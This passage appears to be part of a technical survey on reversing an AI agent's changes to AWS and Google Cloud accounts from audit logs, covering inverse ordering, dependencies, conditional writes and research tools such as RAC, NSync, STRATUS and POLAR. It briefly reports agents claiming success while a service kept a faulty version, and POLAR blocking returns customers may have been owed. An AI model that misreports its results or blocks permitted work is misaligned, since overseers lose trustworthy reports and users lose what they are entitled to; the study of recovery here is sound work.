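The same practice would help an operator who compensates for an agent's calls. Detaching a policy a second time has no further effect, but repeating a refund or an apology does. If the operator records each remedy with the identifier of the original audit entry, the next person can see that the call has already been dealt with.

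## Dependent resources, order of reversal and changes made since

After finding an inverse for each of an agent's calls, an operator has to decide what order to send them in. The obvious rule is to undo the latest call first and work backwards. Koehler and Hoffmann's proof uses this order, which also handles most dependencies. For example, if an agent creates a security group and then starts a virtual machine in it, working backwards removes the machine first, and AWS will then allow the operator to delete the group.

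Some coding tools have an undo command that works this way. OPENDEV, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps a list of its own file operations. When the user asks for an undo, OPENDEV takes the most recent operation off the list and reverses it, using a saved copy of the file if necessary. The list is reliable because one program makes all the changes on it. A cloud audit log is less reliable because it covers many callers, can be out of order and omits some changes.

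### Where reverse log order breaks

An operator can sort CloudTrail's entries by time, but according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents*, the logged time is when the request finished, by the clock of the computer that handled it. If an agent sends several calls at once, they may finish in a different order than it sent them.

This is often harmless, because calls that ran in parallel can't have used each other's results, so the operator can usually undo them in any order. Calls that ran one after the other within the same second cause more trouble. Suppose an agent creates a security group and immediately adds a rule to the database's group that admits traffic from the new one. If the log lists the rule first, an operator working backwards will try to delete the new group while the rule still refers to it, and AWS will reject the deletion with a DependencyViolation error.

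AWS may also reject an inverse call because an earlier one hasn't finished. A request to terminate a machine returns while the machine is still shutting down, and its security group stays in use until the shutdown finishes. Groups used by Lambda functions can take up to 45 minutes to delete, according to *Security Group*, a reference page for an infrastructure-as-code tool. In these cases the operator only has to wait and try again.

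Waiting doesn't help if somebody else has started using the group. AWS's *Why can't I delete a security group* gives a command for finding out:

```
aws ec2 describe-network-interfaces --region us-east-1 \
    --filters Name=group-id,Values=sg-0b11
```

An empty result means no machine or other resource is using the group. The command doesn't list rules in other groups that refer to this one, so the operator has to search for those separately.

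Some deletions also remove other resources, and those removals don't appear in the log. When somebody terminates a virtual machine, EC2 deletes each attached disk whose DeleteOnTermination setting is true. AWS's *How can I prevent my Amazon EBS volumes from deletion* says the default is true for the root disk, which holds the operating system, and false for the others. EC2 doesn't publish a DeleteVolume call for these deletions, according to AWS's *I deleted my Amazon Elastic Block Store (Amazon EBS)*, so an operator who searches the log for deleted disks will miss them. The machine's instance store, which is temporary storage, is also lost, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*.

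The entry for the machine's launch fills only part of this gap. In *How do you find the EBS Volume IDS for a Volume*, a user of AWS's support forum reports that a RunInstances entry included each disk's size, type and DeleteOnTermination setting, but not its identifier. These details are enough to tell which disks were deleted with the machine, provided nobody changed the setting later, but not to pick out the right disk in the Recycle Bin.

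When the operator undoes a launch by terminating the agent's machine, any disk for which the same setting is false remains, and the company keeps paying for it. The operator should list the machine's disks before terminating it, while the live account still shows which ones are attached.

### Sorting by dependency

It's more reliable to work out which resources depend on which, and to use the log's order only where dependencies don't determine the order. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, compensates a group of steps in reverse topological order rather than simply in reverse order of insertion, so it compensates each step only after the steps that depend on it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an add-on for agent frameworks that rebuilds a graph of an agent's actions from its own log and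 sorts it for the same purpose.

An operator can build a similar graph from the identifiers in audit entries:

1. List the resources that the agent created or deleted, with their identifiers.
2. Search the requests in other entries for those identifiers. For example, a request to start a machine contains the identifiers of its subnet and security groups, so the machine depends on both.
3. Search the live account for anything else that refers to the agent's new resources.
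4. Delete each unwanted resource after everything that refers to it, and recreate each missing resource after everything it refers to.

When CloudFormation builds a stack in which resource A refers to resource B, it creates B first, as AWS explains on its blog.

For a deleted resource, these references are usually in the log entries for its creation. If the log no longer has those entries, the graph will be missing some links. The provider will catch some of the resulting mistakes by refusing a call, but it won't report a reference that the operator forgot to restore.

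Some dependencies don't involve an identifier. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents on the same Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty update had left several services running the wrong version of their software. One agent was repairing the services. The other was setting up a test copy of one of them, and read the version number before the first agent corrected it. The first agent hadn't seen the copy when it listed the services, so it didn't repair it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version.

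A cleanup can fail in the same way if a program has copied a setting that the agent changed, because restoring the original setting doesn't change the copy. Searching the log for the value the agent set, as well as for identifiers, will find some of these copies if the value is distinctive, like a version number, but it won't help much if the value is a common one like "true".

### Resources that refer to each other

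Sorting doesn't work if two resources each depend on the other. Suppose the "web" security group admits traffic from the "db" group, and "db" admits traffic from "web". AWS won't delete either group while the other refers to it, and the operator can't recreate either one with all its rules until the other exists.

Treating each rule as a separate item in the graph removes the circular dependency. To delete the groups, the operator revokes both rules and then deletes both groups. To recreate them, the operator creates two groups without those rules and then adds the rules, using the groups' new identifiers. AWS gives the same advice to users of CloudFormation, which rejects a template if two groups contain rules that refer to each other.

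Such loops occur in practice. In Red Hat's *Clear rules from security group before deletion in terminator*, a developer notes that the security groups for a cluster on EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, all refer to each other, so Red Hat's cleanup program couldn't delete them until it had removed all their rules. The developer suggested removing the rules only after a first attempt at deletion failed. That suits a test account, but in a live account the attempt may have failed because a machine still uses the group. Removing the rules would then cut off the machine's network access, so an operator should check for such machines first.

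By default, EC2 also gives a recreated group a rule that allows all outbound traffic. If an engineer had removed this rule from the old group, the operator has to remove it from the new one too.

### Permissions, failed calls and retries

The operator needs permission to make each inverse call, and this permission often differs from the one the agent used. An agent that can delete a security group may not be able to create one, so running the cleanup under the agent's role could fail halfway. For EC2, the operator can check permissions with a dry run, but a deletion that passes the dry run may still fail with a DependencyViolation error.

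Permissions can also change the order of reversal. If the agent removed a permission that the operator's role needs for other repairs, the operator has to restore it before those repairs, wherever the removal appears in the log. If the agent added a permission that the cleanup relies on, the operator should remove it last. Restoring an old bucket policy could take away the operator's right to change the policy again. According to AWS, S3 has a parameter for confirming that the caller intends this. An operator should leave it out unless the loss is deliberate.

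Even with the right permissions, an operator may not know whether a call worked. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that after a timeout, the action may have failed, succeeded or still be in progress. Looking up the result doesn't always settle the question, because a new resource may not be visible yet or the provider may still be working on the request. Sending the request again is safe if both attempts carry the same client token and it is still valid. Once the token has expired, the provider may treat the second attempt as a new request.

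The right response to an error depends on its cause.

| Result | Likely cause | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| UnauthorizedOperation on EC2 | Missing permission | Get the permission before trying again |
| DependencyViolation on EC2 | Something still uses the resource | Find out what, and wait only if it is being deleted |
| 404 from Google's IAM API soon after a creation | The new resource isn't visible yet | Wait and try again |
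| 409 with the status ABORTED from Google's IAM API | Somebody else changed the policy | Read the policy again and work out the change afresh |
| 500, 502, 503 or 504 from Google's IAM API | Temporary fault | Try again after increasing delays |
| Timeout | Unknown | Look for the result, or resend with the same token |

The advice on Google's IAM errors comes from Google Cloud, which also says that retrying the write alone isn't enough after a 409.

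If one inverse call fails permanently, the operator has to decide whether to continue with the rest. Perera and colleagues' software stops at the first failed compensation and reports the error to the user. Zhu and colleagues would let unrelated work continue, but wouldn't reverse a step while anything that depends on it exists or might still appear. Their rule suits a cloud account better. If a machine can't be recreated, the operator should still be able to close a bucket that was left open to the public. But if a request to start a machine in a security group has timed out, the operator shouldn't delete the group until it's clear whether the machine exists.

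Perera and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that an action has no side effects if their software can't find a compensation for it. That assumption would be dangerous on AWS, where TerminateInstances destroys a machine and has no inverse.

### Comparing the live value with the agent's

A cleanup may start hours or days after the agent finished, and other people may have changed the same resources in the meantime. Before restoring an old value, the operator should compare the live value with the one the agent wrote.

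| Live value | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's value | Nobody has changed it since | Restore the old value |
| The old value | Somebody has already undone the change | Nothing |
| A third value | A later writer has changed it | Combine the changes, or ask the later writer |

A match with the agent's value doesn't prove that nobody has changed the setting since. An engineer may have changed it, found that the agent's choice was better and put it back. The log should show both of the engineer's calls, so the operator should still check it for later writes.

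A value that someone has changed since the agent did can still contain the agent's change. Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of what was there, from read-modify-writes, which build on the earlier value. If an engineer has since replaced the agent's policy with one written from scratch, there is nothing left to undo. If the engineer instead read the agent's policy, added a colleague to it and saved the result, the saved policy still contains the agent's changes. Both cases appear in the log as a PutBucketPolicy call, so the operator has to compare the policy documents to tell them apart.

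When a change arrives in the wrong order, Lyu and colleagues' software can undo the later writes, newest first, apply the change and let the affected agents redo their work. It can do this because, before each write, it saves whatever the inverse will need. An operator who did the same in a live account would briefly remove other people's legitimate changes, so it's better to calculate the combined value first and write it once.

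### Conditional writes

Somebody might also change the resource between the operator's comparison and the write. A conditional write, such as one with a Google etag, guards against this. According to Google's API design rule *Resource freshness validation*, a service should normally accept a request without an etag, so an operator who forgets it loses the protection without warning. Deletion requests can also carry an etag, which is useful for undoing a creation.

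AWS is less consistent. Lambda functions have policies that determine who can call them, and AWS's *PutResourcePolicy* describes a call that replaces the whole policy, including permissions added one at a time. The call accepts a revision ID, which works like an etag. According to *AddPermission*, the same parameter helps callers avoid modifying a policy that has changed since they last read it. According to *DeleteResourcePolicy*, a mismatch produces a PreconditionFailedException.

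S3 offers a similar check for files but not for bucket policies. Customers can require the check for deleting files, according to AWS's *Enforce conditional deletes on Amazon S3 buckets*. AWS's documented PutBucketPolicy request can specify the bucket's expected owner, but not its expected policy. The best an operator can do is read the policy immediately before writing and check the log afterwards for anyone else's write.

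Google Cloud's *Optimistic Concurrency Control (OCC)* suggests either retrying the change after a mismatch or asking the user to submit it again. To retry an undo, a program has to fetch the new etag and repeat the comparison with the agent's value. If it fetched only the new etag and resent the same policy, it would erase the change that caused the mismatch.

### Tests on files and databases

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring a state exactly: the whole prior state was recorded, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The paper notes that an audit log may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

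They then tested what happens to later changes during a recovery. A program standing in for the agent edited a text file, and in some cases a second writer edited it afterwards. They tried three ways of undoing the first edit: restoring a saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since, and merging the changes. Testing each method on four files in four scenarios gave 48 observations. In the fourth scenario there was no saved copy, and the program withheld the edit every time. The results for the other three scenarios were as follows.

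| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| To another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| To the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

All four files gave the same results. They differed only in their characters and line endings, so the experiment shows how the three methods behave but not how often each would succeed on real work. In practice, a merge can save an operator some decisions, but someone still has to settle conflicting edits to the same line.

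In Waghmare and Sufi's test with SQLite, a small database program, the agent's call created a table, and another writer then added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the call returned the database to exactly its starting state, but it also erased the other writer's row. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a success. When the test program checked for rows added later before undoing the call, it left the table in place.

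Undoing the creation of a cloud resource can also delete data added since. S3 won't delete a bucket that contains files, but deleting a DynamoDB table also deletes the items in it, whoever added them. An operator should check the contents of any data store before undoing its creation.

Waghmare and Sufi also reversed changes to single rows, on condition that the row still held the agent's value. An illustrative command would be:

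```
UPDATE settings SET value = 'old'
WHERE id = 7 AND value = 'agent';
```

The command restored the agent's row and left later changes to other rows alone. If somebody had since changed the agent's row, the command matched nothing and the later value survived. The command compares values, as described in the previous section, and writes in a single step, which PutBucketPolicy can't do.

Always undoing the latest change can reverse the wrong one. In a test with Git, the version control system, a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's. The usual undo command then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

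All of these tests used small files and databases on a local computer, not cloud accounts, and nobody made a change while a recovery was running. The results are good evidence that careless restoration destroys later work, but they don't show how well the careful methods perform when several people and programs are changing an account at once.

### A session of eight calls

The following invented example puts these rules together. On 20 November an agent replaces a company's web server and changes some access settings. An operator starts undoing its work the next day. After sorting by time, the log shows these calls:

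```
1  14:02:10  AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress  db group: port 5432 from sg-0b11
2  14:02:10  CreateSecurityGroup            web-v2, returns sg-0b11
3  14:02:14  RunInstances                   in sg-0b11, returns i-0b22
4  14:05:41  AttachRolePolicy               role reports, policy ReadFiles
5  14:06:02  PutBucketPolicy                example-reports, new policy
6  14:09:30  RevokeSecurityGroupIngress     db group: port 5432 from sg-0a11
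7  14:09:33  TerminateInstances             i-0a22
8  14:12:20  DeleteSecurityGroup            sg-0a11
```

The session includes creations (2 and 3), paired additions and removals (1, 4 and 6), an overwrite (5) and deletions (7 and 8). Calls 1 and 2 have the same timestamp and are in the wrong order. The request in call 1 contains sg-0b11, an identifier that AWS first returned in call 2, so call 2 must have come first.

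The deletion requests contain only identifiers, so the operator looks for older entries. On 15 September an engineer created sg-0a11 under the name "web", started i-0a22 in it and attached a data disk, vol-0a33. The graph is then as follows, with each arrow meaning "refers to":

```
To remove                       To restore
db rule (1)  --> web-v2 (2)     db rule (6)  --> web (8)
machine (3)  --> web-v2 (2)     machine (7)  --> web (8)
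```

Calls 4 and 5 have no arrows, so the operator can deal with them at any point. Call 4 needs no inverse because it changed nothing. An engineer had already attached the same policy to the same role on 2 October, and the log shows no later detachment.

The operator decides to restore the old server before removing the new one, so that the website stays up. The plan and its results are:

| Inverse call | Undoes | Result |
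|---|---|---|
| CreateSecurityGroup for "web", then its old rules | 8 | Succeeds and returns sg-0c11 |
| RunInstances in sg-0c11 | 7 | Fails, times out, then returns i-0c22 |
| AttachVolume, to attach vol-0a33 to i-0c22 | 7 | Succeeds |
| AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress on the db group, from sg-0c11 | 6 | Succeeds |
| PutBucketPolicy with the old policy | 5 | Held back because somebody has changed the policy |
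| TerminateInstances for i-0b22 | 3 | Succeeds |
| RevokeSecurityGroupIngress on the db group, from sg-0b11 | 1 | Held back because another machine uses web-v2 |
| DeleteSecurityGroup for sg-0b11 | 2 | Held back for the same reason |

The launch first fails because the old server ran with an IAM role that the operator doesn't have permission to give to a machine. A dry run would have revealed this earlier. An administrator grants the permission, but the next attempt times out. The operator resends the request with the same client token, and AWS returns the machine that the previous attempt had started, whereas a request without the token might have started a second one.

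Attaching vol-0a33 to the new machine takes a separate call, even though the agent never made a call to detach it. By default, this disk survives when its machine is terminated, so it is still in the account. The root disk is gone, and the company has no snapshot of it and no Recycle Bin rule, so the new machine starts from the original disk image, without anything engineers installed on the old one since September.

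The operator then reads the bucket policy and finds that it matches neither the agent's version nor the old one. An engineer has edited the agent's version, adding a statement that lets Maria read the files. The operator adds that statement to the old policy and asks the engineer to check the result, since nobody has used that combination before. S3 can't make the write conditional, so the operator reads the bucket's policy once more just before sending the new one.

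Before terminating the agent's machine, the operator takes a snapshot of its disk, because customers have been using the new website for a day. The operator then searches for anything else in the web-v2 group and finds another engineer's test machine. Revoking the agent's database rule would cut that machine off from the database, so the operator leaves the rule and the group in place until the engineer has moved the machine to the restored group.

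The account now differs from its starting state in these ways.

| Item | Before the agent | After the cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | i-0a22 | i-0c22, with a new public address |
| Root disk | Two months of engineers' changes | A fresh copy of the original image |
| Web group | sg-0a11 | sg-0c11, with the same rules |
| Database rule for the web group | From sg-0a11 | From sg-0c11, with a new rule identifier |
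| Bucket policy | The old policy | The old policy and Maria's access |
| web-v2 group and its database rule | Didn't exist | Still there until the test machine moves |

The data disk and the role's permissions are the same as before. The operator can use a map from old identifiers to new ones to update whatever still refers to the old ones. Maria's access is a difference the operator kept on purpose. Only the engineers' work on the root disk is permanently lost, and the log has no entry for that disk's deletion.

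## How well planners, rule tables and language models find restoring calls

An operator can undo a session of eight calls by hand, but an agent may make hundreds. Researchers have built several programs that find or run restoring calls automatically. No published study appears to measure how often such a program can restore an AWS or Google Cloud account from audit entries alone. Most of these programs save the prior state before a change. One exception, NSync, reads CloudTrail, but it updates Terraform files to match the changes instead of reversing them. The results for these programs still show which parts of a restoration a program can do once it has the old values.

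### Planning from a checkpoint

While developing a product on AWS, Weber, Wada and colleagues had trouble cleaning up the account after each test, as they describe in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (2012). Reversing the calls one at a time didn't always work. For example, changing an autoscaling group's rules also changes the number of running machines. If an operator terminates the extra machines before restoring the rules, the group normally starts replacements.

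Their tool adds two commands to AWS's own. The first records the state of the account's resources as a checkpoint. The second gives that state to an AI planner as a goal, and the planner searches for calls that lead there from the current state. Here is an invented example:

```
Checkpoint      M running, disk D attached to M, address E assigned to M
Current state   M stopped, disk D detached, address E unassigned
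Plan            attach D to M, start M, assign E to M
```

The planner compares two states, so its plan doesn't depend on which calls led from one to the other. If an agent had detached and reattached the disk ten times before detaching it again, the plan would be the same. Log entries in the wrong order and calls that succeed without changing anything therefore don't cause problems. But somebody has to take the checkpoint before the agent starts, and a rollback also reverses everyone else's changes since then unless the operator edits the goal.

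Plans can also include backup routes. If a call fails and the goal is still reachable, the tool tries another way of getting there.

By 2013 the model had 35 actions for virtual machines, disks, snapshots, Elastic IP addresses, security groups, autoscaling groups and tags. It left out IAM and S3, and it could create and delete security groups but not change their rules, so it couldn't have reversed most changes to access. In practice, Weber and colleagues never needed a plan longer than 20 steps. Running a ten-step plan took about 145 seconds, which is short compared with most outages.

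They also used the planner to check in advance whether operations are undoable. For each operation, the checker lists the states it could start from and the states it could lead to, then uses the planner to look for a route back from each. The operation fails if any route is missing. Checking the whole model took 11.0 seconds for 1,330 planning problems, or about 8 milliseconds each. The result stays valid until somebody changes the list of properties that must be restorable.

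Those 11 seconds were for a check on a simplified model. In the full model, deleting a disk can succeed or end in an "unrecoverable failure", which no plan can reverse. Before the check, Weber and colleagues removed such failures and a few properties, and added their pseudo-deletes. The check therefore shows that the changes can be undone if every call works and nothing is permanently deleted.

The checker can also examine a single call in the account's current state. More calls pass this way because the checker ignores situations that can't currently arise, but the tool has to query the account first, which takes time. Wada and Weber suggest blocking a call that fails the check, or replacing it with a roughly equivalent one that the planner can undo.

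Planning time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020) describes a later version of the tool that searches for parts of the plan in parallel and gradually improves the plan until it finds the best one or runs out of time. In the experiments, this effectively avoided the exponential growth. Gradual improvement suits an outage, when getting a plan quickly matters more than getting the shortest one.

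An operator without a checkpoint could build the goal from old audit entries and use the planner to work out the order of the calls, which is difficult to do from the log. But the planner can't check whether the goal is right. If the operator's search of the log returns an out-of-date setting, the planner will find a valid way to restore the wrong value. If the search returns nothing, the planner can't supply the missing value. The operator can leave that setting out of the goal, but then the agent's value will probably remain.

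### Pairing each call with its inverse

A rule table is simpler than a planner. It pairs each call with its inverse, such as CreateSecurityGroup with DeleteSecurityGroup, and specifies where to find the inverse's parameters. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), the add-on by Perera and colleagues, works this way for any tool an agent can call.

RAC intercepts each tool call and saves the call's inputs, result and status in its own log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and reverses the earlier calls if neither works. For example, it reverses "book flight" by calling "cancel flight" with the confirmation reference from the booking's response. A developer can write these pairings in the agent's settings, or a tool's maker can publish them in the tool's MCP description. If RAC finds no pairing in either place, it prompts a language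 model for one.

Such rules work well for creations and for paired additions and removals, but they can't reverse an overwrite if the log has only the new value. RAC's log includes the results of reads, whereas CloudTrail omits the response to most read-only calls. If an agent reads a bucket policy before replacing it, RAC could take the old policy from its log and pass it to the inverse call, although Perera and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

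They argue against leaving recovery to the agent's own model. Recovery then depends on the model's reasoning ability and the examples in its prompt, and every failed attempt adds text that makes another mistake more likely. A model that plans the whole task in advance has to anticipate every failure and make a new plan when it misses one. In one test, SagaLLM, a framework that plans this way, went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

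To test recovery from failures that the prompt doesn't mention, Perera and colleagues wrote three tasks. Each agent tried each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and succeeded this often:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
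| Book three flights when the third always fails, then cancel the first two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to cleaning up after an agent, because it requires undoing calls that have already succeeded. RAC did best on it but still failed once. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four methods failed the flight task every time. The ordinary agent using that model also handled the permanently broken machines in all three attempts, so part of RAC's advantage may come from pairing it with a weak model. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods with confidence. The comparison with SagaLLM is also less reliable because SagaLLM's published code didn't work and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

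In most of the tests, RAC used a language model to identify inverses, so these results also don't show that language models are bad at that task. RAC runs the compensations itself and controls their order. A similar division of work could suit AWS, where writing rules by hand for over 15,000 APIs would take a long time. A model could draft the table, and an engineer could check the rows for the calls that their agents make.

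RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. Without this assumption, an agent couldn't even print a line of text, because printing can't be undone. RAC also reverses everything in its log after a failure it can't work around. An operator cleaning up after an agent will often want to keep some of its changes, so a rule table for audit logs would need a way to select which entries to reverse.

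A program can also store the inverse along with the call. An organisation using *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, registers each action's inverse when the action runs. The old value usually still exists then, so a program can copy it into the inverse. The framework keeps these records in memory, using up to half of the computer's RAM by default, and discards some when it runs out of room. A rollback runs the most recent inverses in reverse order and continues even if one fails, whereas RAC stops at the first failure.

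Keeping a list of calls without their inverses helps very little. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business workflows in which a call succeeded but its confirmation was lost. The agents used two small Llama models and completed the workflows 84% of the time when nothing went wrong. In the cases they could normally complete, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. A recovery method that kept a local journal of calls, but had no inverses and no way to check the remote service, recovered 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for simply retrying.

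The journal's main weakness was that it couldn't show whether the unconfirmed call had gone through. But a cloud provider writes the audit log entry and includes the outcome, so an operator may only have to wait for the entry to arrive.

### Reading CloudTrail with a language model

NSync is the closest of these programs to inverting a cloud audit log, because it starts from real CloudTrail entries. Yang and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

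1. The program removes reads, repeated attempts and irrelevant fields such as timestamps.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and lists the identifiers of the resources involved.
3. Fixed rules reduce the calls on each resource to their lasting effect. If a disk was attached, detached and attached again, for example, the rules keep a single attachment.
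4. An agent edits the Terraform files and compares them with the live account until they match.

An undo program could reuse the first two steps, which remove much of the clutter. In the largest of the five test projects, the average log had about 3,700 entries, only eight of which recorded changes. The language model labels calls reliably if it doesn't receive too many at once. In a test with 190 calls, accuracy dropped sharply in batches of more than 140, and Yang and colleagues chose batches of 40.

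The third step would discard information that an undo needs. Take these invented entries for a Lambda function:

```
09:10  engineer  UpdateFunctionConfiguration   timeout 30
11:45  agent     UpdateFunctionConfiguration   timeout 5
```

NSync needs only the current time limit of 5 seconds to update the Terraform files, but an operator needs the overwritten limit of 30 seconds to undo the agent's change. If the agent then deleted the function, NSync's rules would keep the deletion and drop both updates, even though an operator rebuilding the function would want the engineer's settings.

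Over three attempts, NSync succeeded in 97% of its scenarios and the off-the-shelf Claude agent in 71%. Further tests on one project suggest that much of NSync's success depends on access to the live account. When Yang and colleagues removed the tool that compares the Terraform files with the account, NSync's three-attempt success rate fell from 98% to 60%. When they gave the agent the log without first labelling and condensing it, the rate stayed at 98%, but the agent used about 30% more text. An undo program couldn't get overwritten values from the live account.

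The Claude agent sometimes concluded that applying the old Terraform files would fix the mismatch. This would have undone the change, when NSync's task was to record it. But it would be the right answer for an operator who has up-to-date Terraform files and wants to remove an agent's changes.

NSync also assumes that every change it finds should stay. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which changes to revert. An undo program must also make this choice, and can't do so from the calls alone if the agent and an engineer used the same credentials.

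### Saving the state before each repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, avoid the search for old values by saving them. STRATUS is a group of AI agents that repair faults in software running on Kubernetes. One agent plans and carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, and another undoes the repair if it makes matters worse. To decide, STRATUS calculates a severity score before and after the repair:

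severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. STRATUS keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before, and otherwise returns to the starting state. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair installs a faulty software image and raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

The undo agent is much simpler than the repair agent. For each command, STRATUS saves the earlier state of the affected object on a stack. The undo agent restores these states, latest first, until the stack is empty. Chen and colleagues call the agent "arguably not intelligent" and are exploring a version in which a language model can choose to undo only some commands.

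This works well on Kubernetes because Kubernetes makes the cluster match whatever object description a user submits. The same method would restore an S3 bucket policy, but it could not bring back a terminated EC2 instance with its old identifier. STRATUS refuses commands that cannot be undone, or changes them so that they can be. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

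Chen and colleagues measured how much the undo helped by removing it. The following results are for 13 repair problems with GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed repair, then tries another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Tries another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Makes one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

The difference is large, though thirteen problems is a small sample. Retrying without an undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because the failed repairs left the system harder to fix.

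The experiment doesn't measure how accurately the undo restored each state. Chen and colleagues assume that the undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time, but an operator in a shared cloud account can't rely on either assumption. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

### Looking for an inverse before the call

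A program can also search for an inverse before the agent makes a call, and block the call if it doesn't find one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a rule table that a person writes for each set of tools. Each step of a possible undo gets a score between 0 and 1, based on how confident that person is in the rule.

| What the table says about the call | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call reverses it exactly | w |
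| It is reversible under a certain condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates for it with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The undo gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose a booking can be cancelled for a small fee, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, so the agent may book. If the same plan also sent an email, the score would be 0.

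Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, were for the four weaker models at the airline. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, especially at the shop, where it blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to. GPT-OSS-120B's score at the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

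The search for inverses may not have produced even the airline gains. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline's table has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full table. Blocking nearly every change may have been enough to avoid many of a weak model's mistakes.

POLAR never ran the inverses it found, so its tests can't show how many would have worked. A table like POLAR's could still help sort audit entries after an incident. A program could invert the calls with high scores and pass the rest to a person, who could better judge whether a fee or a leftover resource is acceptable.

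### APIs that return undo information

Providers could remove much of this work by supplying the undo themselves. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose this as part of their design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. The shell would save the old version of any file a command changes on the user's computer. It couldn't do the same for a cloud provider's data, so it would block outside API calls unless the user allowed them.

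Gyawali and colleagues propose two mechanisms for outside APIs. An "undo stub" is a routine that the API's developer writes for each call to reverse it as far as possible. An "undo context" is information returned with the response to the original call. It includes any limits on undoing the call, such as a deadline, and whatever the caller needs to start the undo. A service that relies on two others with undo periods of 7 and 30 days would return the earlier deadline. The researchers note that some calls may have no undo, and that a cloud API might undo an action but not the payment for it.

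AWS already does a little of this. StopInstances returns each machine's previous state, and Secrets Manager returns the date when a deletion becomes final. With a full undo context, the response to PutBucketPolicy might include something like this:

```
undoContext
  undoCall         RestoreBucketPolicy
  previousPolicy   saved-copy-4f1c
  undoBefore       2026-12-20
```

CloudTrail records the responses to calls that make changes, so the context should also appear in the audit entry. The operator could then undo the change without searching older entries or needing the agent's cooperation. Returning a reference to a saved copy would be better than returning the old policy itself, because it would keep secrets and oversized values out of the log.

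The provider would have to store the old values, control who can restore them, and handle changes made after the agent's. For files, Gyawali and colleagues suggest comparing version numbers and asking the user what to do if another command has since changed the same file. An API's undo routine would need a similar check, or it could erase an engineer's later work. They present all of this as future research and haven't built or tested it for outside APIs.

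### The missing test

The five main programs differ in where they get old values, and their tests measured different things.

| Program | Source of old values | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues' planner | A checkpoint | Planning speed and whether a route back exists |
| RAC | Its own log of the agent's tool calls | Tasks completed, time and cost |
| NSync | None, since it doesn't need them | Whether Terraform files match the account |
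| STRATUS | States saved before each command | Faults repaired |
| POLAR | None, since it never runs the undo | Score on customer service tasks |

Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works on AI agents in their survey offer any rollback mechanism, and that even fewer can undo effects outside the agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a related measure called record fidelity, which is whether the log records each action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log could score well on this measure and still lack the information needed for an undo. For example, the entry for PutBucketPolicy has enough detail to repeat the call but doesn't contain the old policy.

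Researchers could test programs directly on Yang and colleagues' scenarios, each of which has a known starting configuration, a change and a CloudTrail log. They could give a program the log and the changed account, ask it to restore the starting configuration, and compare the result with the original. Separate scores for creations, paired calls, overwrites and deletions would be more informative than one average, because a test with many creations would be easy to pass.

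The test would need some changes to be realistic. Terraform builds each test account shortly before the change, so a log covering the whole period would contain most of the old values. In a company's account, many settings are older than the 90-day event history. Researchers could imitate this by hiding some of the older log entries. They should also have someone else edit a few of the same resources afterwards, since Waghmare and Sufi found that later changes affect which recovery methods are safe. Google Cloud would need its own test because its log entries have different fields, and Yang and colleagues ran NSync only on AWS.

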